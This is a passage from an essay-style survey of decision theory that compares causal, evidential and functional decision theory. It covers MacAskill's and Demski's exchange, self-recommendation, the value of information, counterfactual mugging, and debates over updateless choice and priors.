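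MacAskill suggests using CDT to assess acts, dispositions and procedures separately. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, defecting is the right act, but it may be right to be a cooperative person, because other people can often tell what you are like and may give you better opportunities later. He sees no contradiction in calling the disposition rational and the resulting act irrational, because they are two different things.

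On this view, Yudkowsky and Soares are looking for the best procedure to have, while CDT and EDT are standards for judging acts, so it is odd to compare them as rivals. MacAskill also doubts that FDT is the best procedure. Yudkowsky and Soares say that anyone would be glad to hear that a beloved daughter followed FDT, and that it would be strange to have to hide textbooks about the correct theory from her. MacAskill replies that which theory a parent would want her to follow depends on the world she lives in and on what the parent knows. If a long-dead predictor had filled the boxes, and MacAskill knew what was in them but his daughter did not, he would hope that she followed CDT. In everyday life he would want her to use rules of thumb, because calculating with any of the three theories would take too long.

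Demski replied in the comments on MacAskill's essay that keeping these levels apart clarifies the argument for FDT but does not block it. He thinks the best procedures should follow the best policies, which should take the best acts. He adds that MacAskill's approach also lets us assess an algorithm's output for a given input. In Bomb, changing this output also changes what happens in a predictor that runs the same algorithm, so even by causal standards, the best output on seeing the bomb is "Left".

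MacAskill can accept that "Left" is the best output of the agent's deliberation and still say that the best act is to take the Right box. But the agent cannot follow both verdicts, since she will take Right only if her deliberation ends in "Right". Demski therefore has to explain why the agent should follow the verdict on outputs, and MacAskill why she should follow the verdict on acts. MacAskill can point out that moral philosophers are used to such conflicts. For example, a devoted parent may do something wrong out of a devotion that is good on the whole. But the agent with the bomb is in a stranger position, because she knows about the conflict while she is deciding.

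Assessing dispositions by their effects does not give FDT's defenders everything they want, although MacAskill says he thinks it can. If the prediction was made before the agent was born, being disposed to take one box has no effect on it and only costs her $1,000. CDT then counts both the disposition and the act of taking one box as mistakes.

### Whether a theory should recommend itself

One reason to expect acts and policies to agree, according to Yudkowsky and Soares, is that the correct decision theory should endorse its own use. This is Meacham's test of self-recommendation, an idea he took from Skyrms. Skyrms observed that choosing a decision rule for a series of problems is itself a decision problem, and that a sufficiently general rule should apply to it.

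In his comments on MacAskill's essay, Demski says that every theory's recommended acts are best by its own standard. But if followers of CDT and EDT could choose how to decide later problems, they would often choose FDT, while FDT agents would keep their own theory. He describes this as a real difference between the theories.

A theory can fail this test even if nothing is wrong with it. Suppose an agent knows that a coin landed heads, but also knows that she will forget this before she can bet. By EDT's standard, she would do better to always bet on heads than to follow EDT with a faulty memory. Meacham excludes such agents, and adds that CDT and EDT both pass the test if the remaining agents can bind themselves.

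Passing the test of self-recommendation does not show much either, since recommending itself is at most a necessary condition for a good theory. Alphabetical decision theory, which selects the option that comes first in alphabetical order, would pass when the options are alphabetical, causal, evidential and functional decision theory.

Whether causal decision theory (CDT) recommends itself in Newcomb's problem depends on when the agent asks. Before the predictor has examined her, a follower of CDT wants to become a one-boxer. Afterwards she ranks two-boxers first, so CDT recommends itself when she has to choose. If the prediction came before her birth, she ranks two-boxers first throughout her life. A defender of FDT can still object that this ranking leaves her poor, but not that her theory recommends against itself. CDT recommends against itself only before the prediction, and a causal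 theorist sees no reason to judge the act from that point.

### The value of information

Yudkowsky and Soares also rely on a familiar idea from economics, that a fully rational agent should never expect new information to make her worse off. If she thinks the information may be false, she can ignore it. Followers of EDT violate this principle when they pay for a blindfold before facing the transparent boxes. If the predictor takes the blindfold into account, they can expect $990,000 with it and $11,000 without it, so they would pay up to $979,000 for it.

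One can construct a similar case for CDT from the mechanical blackmail problem. A follower of CDT pays $1,000 when the letter arrives. Suppose she can make herself permanently unreachable before the blackmailer decides what to do. The blackmailer will then expect no payment and will run the program only by mistake, with a probability of 0.0009. Her expected loss falls to $900, so she should pay up to $100 to make herself unreachable.

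An FDT agent who compares whole policies has no need to avoid information. She can do anything with a piece of information that she could do without it, by following a policy that prescribes the same act whatever she learns. Her best informed policy is therefore at least as good as her best uninformed one. Followers of CDT and EDT have no such guarantee, because they choose afresh once they have the information, and other people can foresee how they will choose. The argument assumes that others respond only to what she would do. If a blackmailer targeted everyone with a working letterbox, getting rid of the letterbox would be worthwhile under any theory.

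A causal theorist can reply that the economists' principle, that a rational agent should never want to avoid information, concerns one person learning about a world that does not react to her. When other people are involved, ignorance can benefit anyone. A father who could not hear a robber's threats would be safer because the robber would see no point in making them. Being able to hear exposes him to threats only because others know how he would respond. It is therefore unclear why the principle should hold for an agent who lives among people who can predict what she will do with information.

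### Counterfactual mugging

The hitchhiker and the agent with transparent boxes have already gained something from their dispositions when they act. In counterfactual mugging, which Dai used to introduce updateless choice, the agent has gained nothing, even though the predictor has made no mistake.

The predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor gives her $10,000, but only if it predicts that she would have paid on tails. She knows all of this and trusts the predictor completely. The coin has landed tails, and she will never meet the predictor again. Should she pay?

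If the predictor is never wrong, the two policies have these values before the toss:

Pay: 0.5 × $10,000 + 0.5 × (−$100) = $4,950.

Refuse: 0.5 × $0 + 0.5 × $0 = $0.

Paying is still the better policy with a fallible predictor, as long as the predictor is right more than 50.5% of the time. Before the toss, a follower of CDT would gladly commit to paying. But once she has seen tails, paying costs her $100 and gains her nothing, so followers of CDT and EDT refuse. An FDT agent still counts the $10,000 she would have received after heads, so she pays.

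Some common defences of FDT's odder recommendations do not work in counterfactual mugging. Defenders say that people who would take the Left box in Bomb almost never find a bomb in it, but half of the people who would pay the mugger have to pay. Gauthier's 1994 test requires the hitchhiker to pay but not the person facing the mugger, because paying would leave her $100 worse off than if she had never committed herself.

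The simulation argument may give her a reason to pay if the predictor has to simulate her. After heads, it would simulate an agent who sees tails, so an agent who sees tails could be either the real person or the simulation. If she gives each possibility a probability of one half and cares about the real person's money, paying is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, even under CDT. As in Bomb, the argument fails if the predictor can foresee her choice without creating anyone who might be her.

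In the comments on MacAskill's essay, Demski uses game theory to describe a disagreement of this kind. A game theorist can draw a problem like this as a tree that starts with the coin toss. Updateless theories recommend the strategy with the best expected result from the start of the tree. Standard theories also require the strategy to be best from every later point, as if the game began there. In counterfactual mugging, no strategy meets both conditions, because paying is best from the start and refusing is best after tails.

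### How far back to judge the policy

If an agent should judge her policy from an earlier standpoint, she needs to know which one. In the original case, she can judge it from just before the toss. But if the predictor tossed the coin before she was born, and one of the first things she learned was that it had landed tails, she may never have expected to profit from a policy of paying.

FDT's equation does not settle what she should do, because the answer depends on how she divides what she knows between her probabilities, P, and her observations, x. If she counts the result of the toss as an observation, heads still has probability one half under P, and she pays. If she includes the result in P, heads has probability zero, and she refuses. Yudkowsky and Soares do not provide a general rule for making this division.

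Meacham considers a similar case, in which an agent's initial beliefs already include what is in both of Newcomb's boxes. She will take both boxes even if she follows EDT and can bind herself at any time. Meacham does not think the "why ain'cha rich?" argument applies to her, because she never expected to be richer if she took only one. An updateless agent therefore gains from ignoring something she knows only if her initial beliefs did not include it.

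Meacham's rule uses the agent's initial beliefs, and he discusses what these might be in a long footnote. Kollin, who has commented on the theory online, doubts that philosophers discuss it much. He suggests this may be because Meacham mainly uses it to refute a claim about binding and discusses its independent interest only in the footnote.

Meacham first considers using the beliefs that the agent started life with. He finds this uncomfortable, because it seems arbitrary to prefer her first beliefs to, say, her last. If she initially gave heads a probability of h, paying the mugger is the better policy when h × $10,000 is greater than (1 − h) × $100, that is, when h is above about 1%. Someone who began life almost certain that the coin would land tails should therefore refuse, even if she had no good reason for that belief.

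He prefers to use the beliefs the agent ought to have if she had no evidence, which he calls "ur-priors". These do not depend on the accidents of her early life, but philosophers disagree about whether everyone should have the same ones. If people can rationally have different ur-priors, two agents who now agree about every fact could still disagree about whether to pay.

Dennis Whitcomb suggested a third option, which is to use the initial beliefs of an ideal person in the agent's situation. This could give a different answer if the predictor, instead of tossing a coin, checked whether the trillionth digit of pi is even and treated "even" as heads and "odd" as tails. An ordinary person would initially give each result a probability of about one half, but if an ideal person knows all of mathematics, she would have known the digit from the start. If it is odd, she never expected to gain from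 paying, so an agent who judges by her beliefs should refuse.

Several people have asked Meacham why an agent should do what seemed reasonable by her initial beliefs instead of her current ones. He replies that if "reasonable" means maximising expected utility in the standard way, the question assumes that his theory is false. If it means following his theory, an agent who pays the mugger is doing what is reasonable by her current beliefs too. He defends the theory by arguing that its answers are intuitively correct, but many people find paying intuitively wrong, so for them this case counts against the theory.

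More recent writers have worried about agents with bad initial beliefs. In *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024), Martín Soto accepts that updateless choice is exactly right for an agent who only wants to do as well as possible by her prior (her initial probabilities). But he thinks updateless agents would probably do worse on average in complex environments, partly because of "trapped priors", initial beliefs whose influence they cannot escape.

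A hypothetical rival to the mugger illustrates the danger. The rival would give $10,000 to anyone who would refuse to pay the mugger. If the agent initially thought the rival was more than about half as likely to exist as the mugger, her best policy by those beliefs is to refuse. She would still refuse if she later met the mugger and learned for certain that there was no rival, because she chose her policy using her initial beliefs, which gave weight to the rival's existence.

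Soto's other worry is that updateless agents would fail to coordinate. Suppose two agents have to divide $100 and get nothing if their demands add up to more than that. Each reasons as if she knew nothing about the other and concludes that it is best to demand $60 whatever happens. If one of them were willing to respond to what she later learned, she could accept $40, but neither is, so both get nothing.

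In an online discussion, *Is it possible for all possible priors to converge on optimal behavior*, Soto considers the reply that an agent's prior can allow for its own shortcomings. He agrees that this helps, but says the prior has to end somewhere, well before the agent knows enough to commit herself to anything forever. Another participant answered that trapped priors result from a faulty way of forming beliefs, and that updateless choice should fix such problems. This may be right for an ideal reasoner with a rich enough prior, but it is less reassuring for a person who has to choose a policy using the beliefs she happens to have.

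Even supporters of updateless choice now make more limited claims for it. In *Coherent Care*, Demski argues against versions of CDT and EDT that simply update on whatever the agent observes, but he does not try to show that updateless decision theory is perfect, and he tries to leave room for other views. On one such view, an agent should choose a policy from some standpoint between her birth and the present, after she has learned enough to choose sensibly but before the relevant predictions are made.

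### Caring about one's actual self

Dai has suggested that people resist paying the mugger because of what they value. They seem to care especially about the person they actually are, and updateless decision theory does not allow for this.

Suppose an agent who has seen tails cares w times as much about the person she would have been after heads as about herself. Heads and tails were equally likely, so she should pay if w × $10,000 is greater than $100, which means w is above 1%. If she does not care what would have happened to her after heads, she should refuse. She can understand the predictor and the probabilities perfectly and still refuse, because her preferences differ from an FDT agent's.

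One commenter on MacAskill's essay pointed out that even a person who cares only about her actual self would want to bind herself to the Left box before opening her eyes and seeing the bomb. If she later takes Right, the commenter argued, it is only because she failed to make a commitment that would have been good for her. Another commenter replied that she had made no commitment and that, given her values, taking Right is rational. He did not know how to rebut this without showing that such values are wrong.

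The first commenter then proposed that she could become updateless from that moment on if she counted only the interests of people who had failed to bind themselves and had seen a bomb. She would then take Right. The other commenter objected that she would no longer be selfish in the ordinary way, and that a human probably could not make the change permanent.

Dai is not sure that people are justified in caring about their actual selves in this way, and thinks such values are probably irrelevant or undesirable in an AI. If people are justified, an agent who sees tails may be rational to refuse to pay, although she would have been equally rational to bind herself to pay a minute earlier. Before the toss, she might have been the person who would get the $10,000, but once the coin has landed tails she knows she is not.
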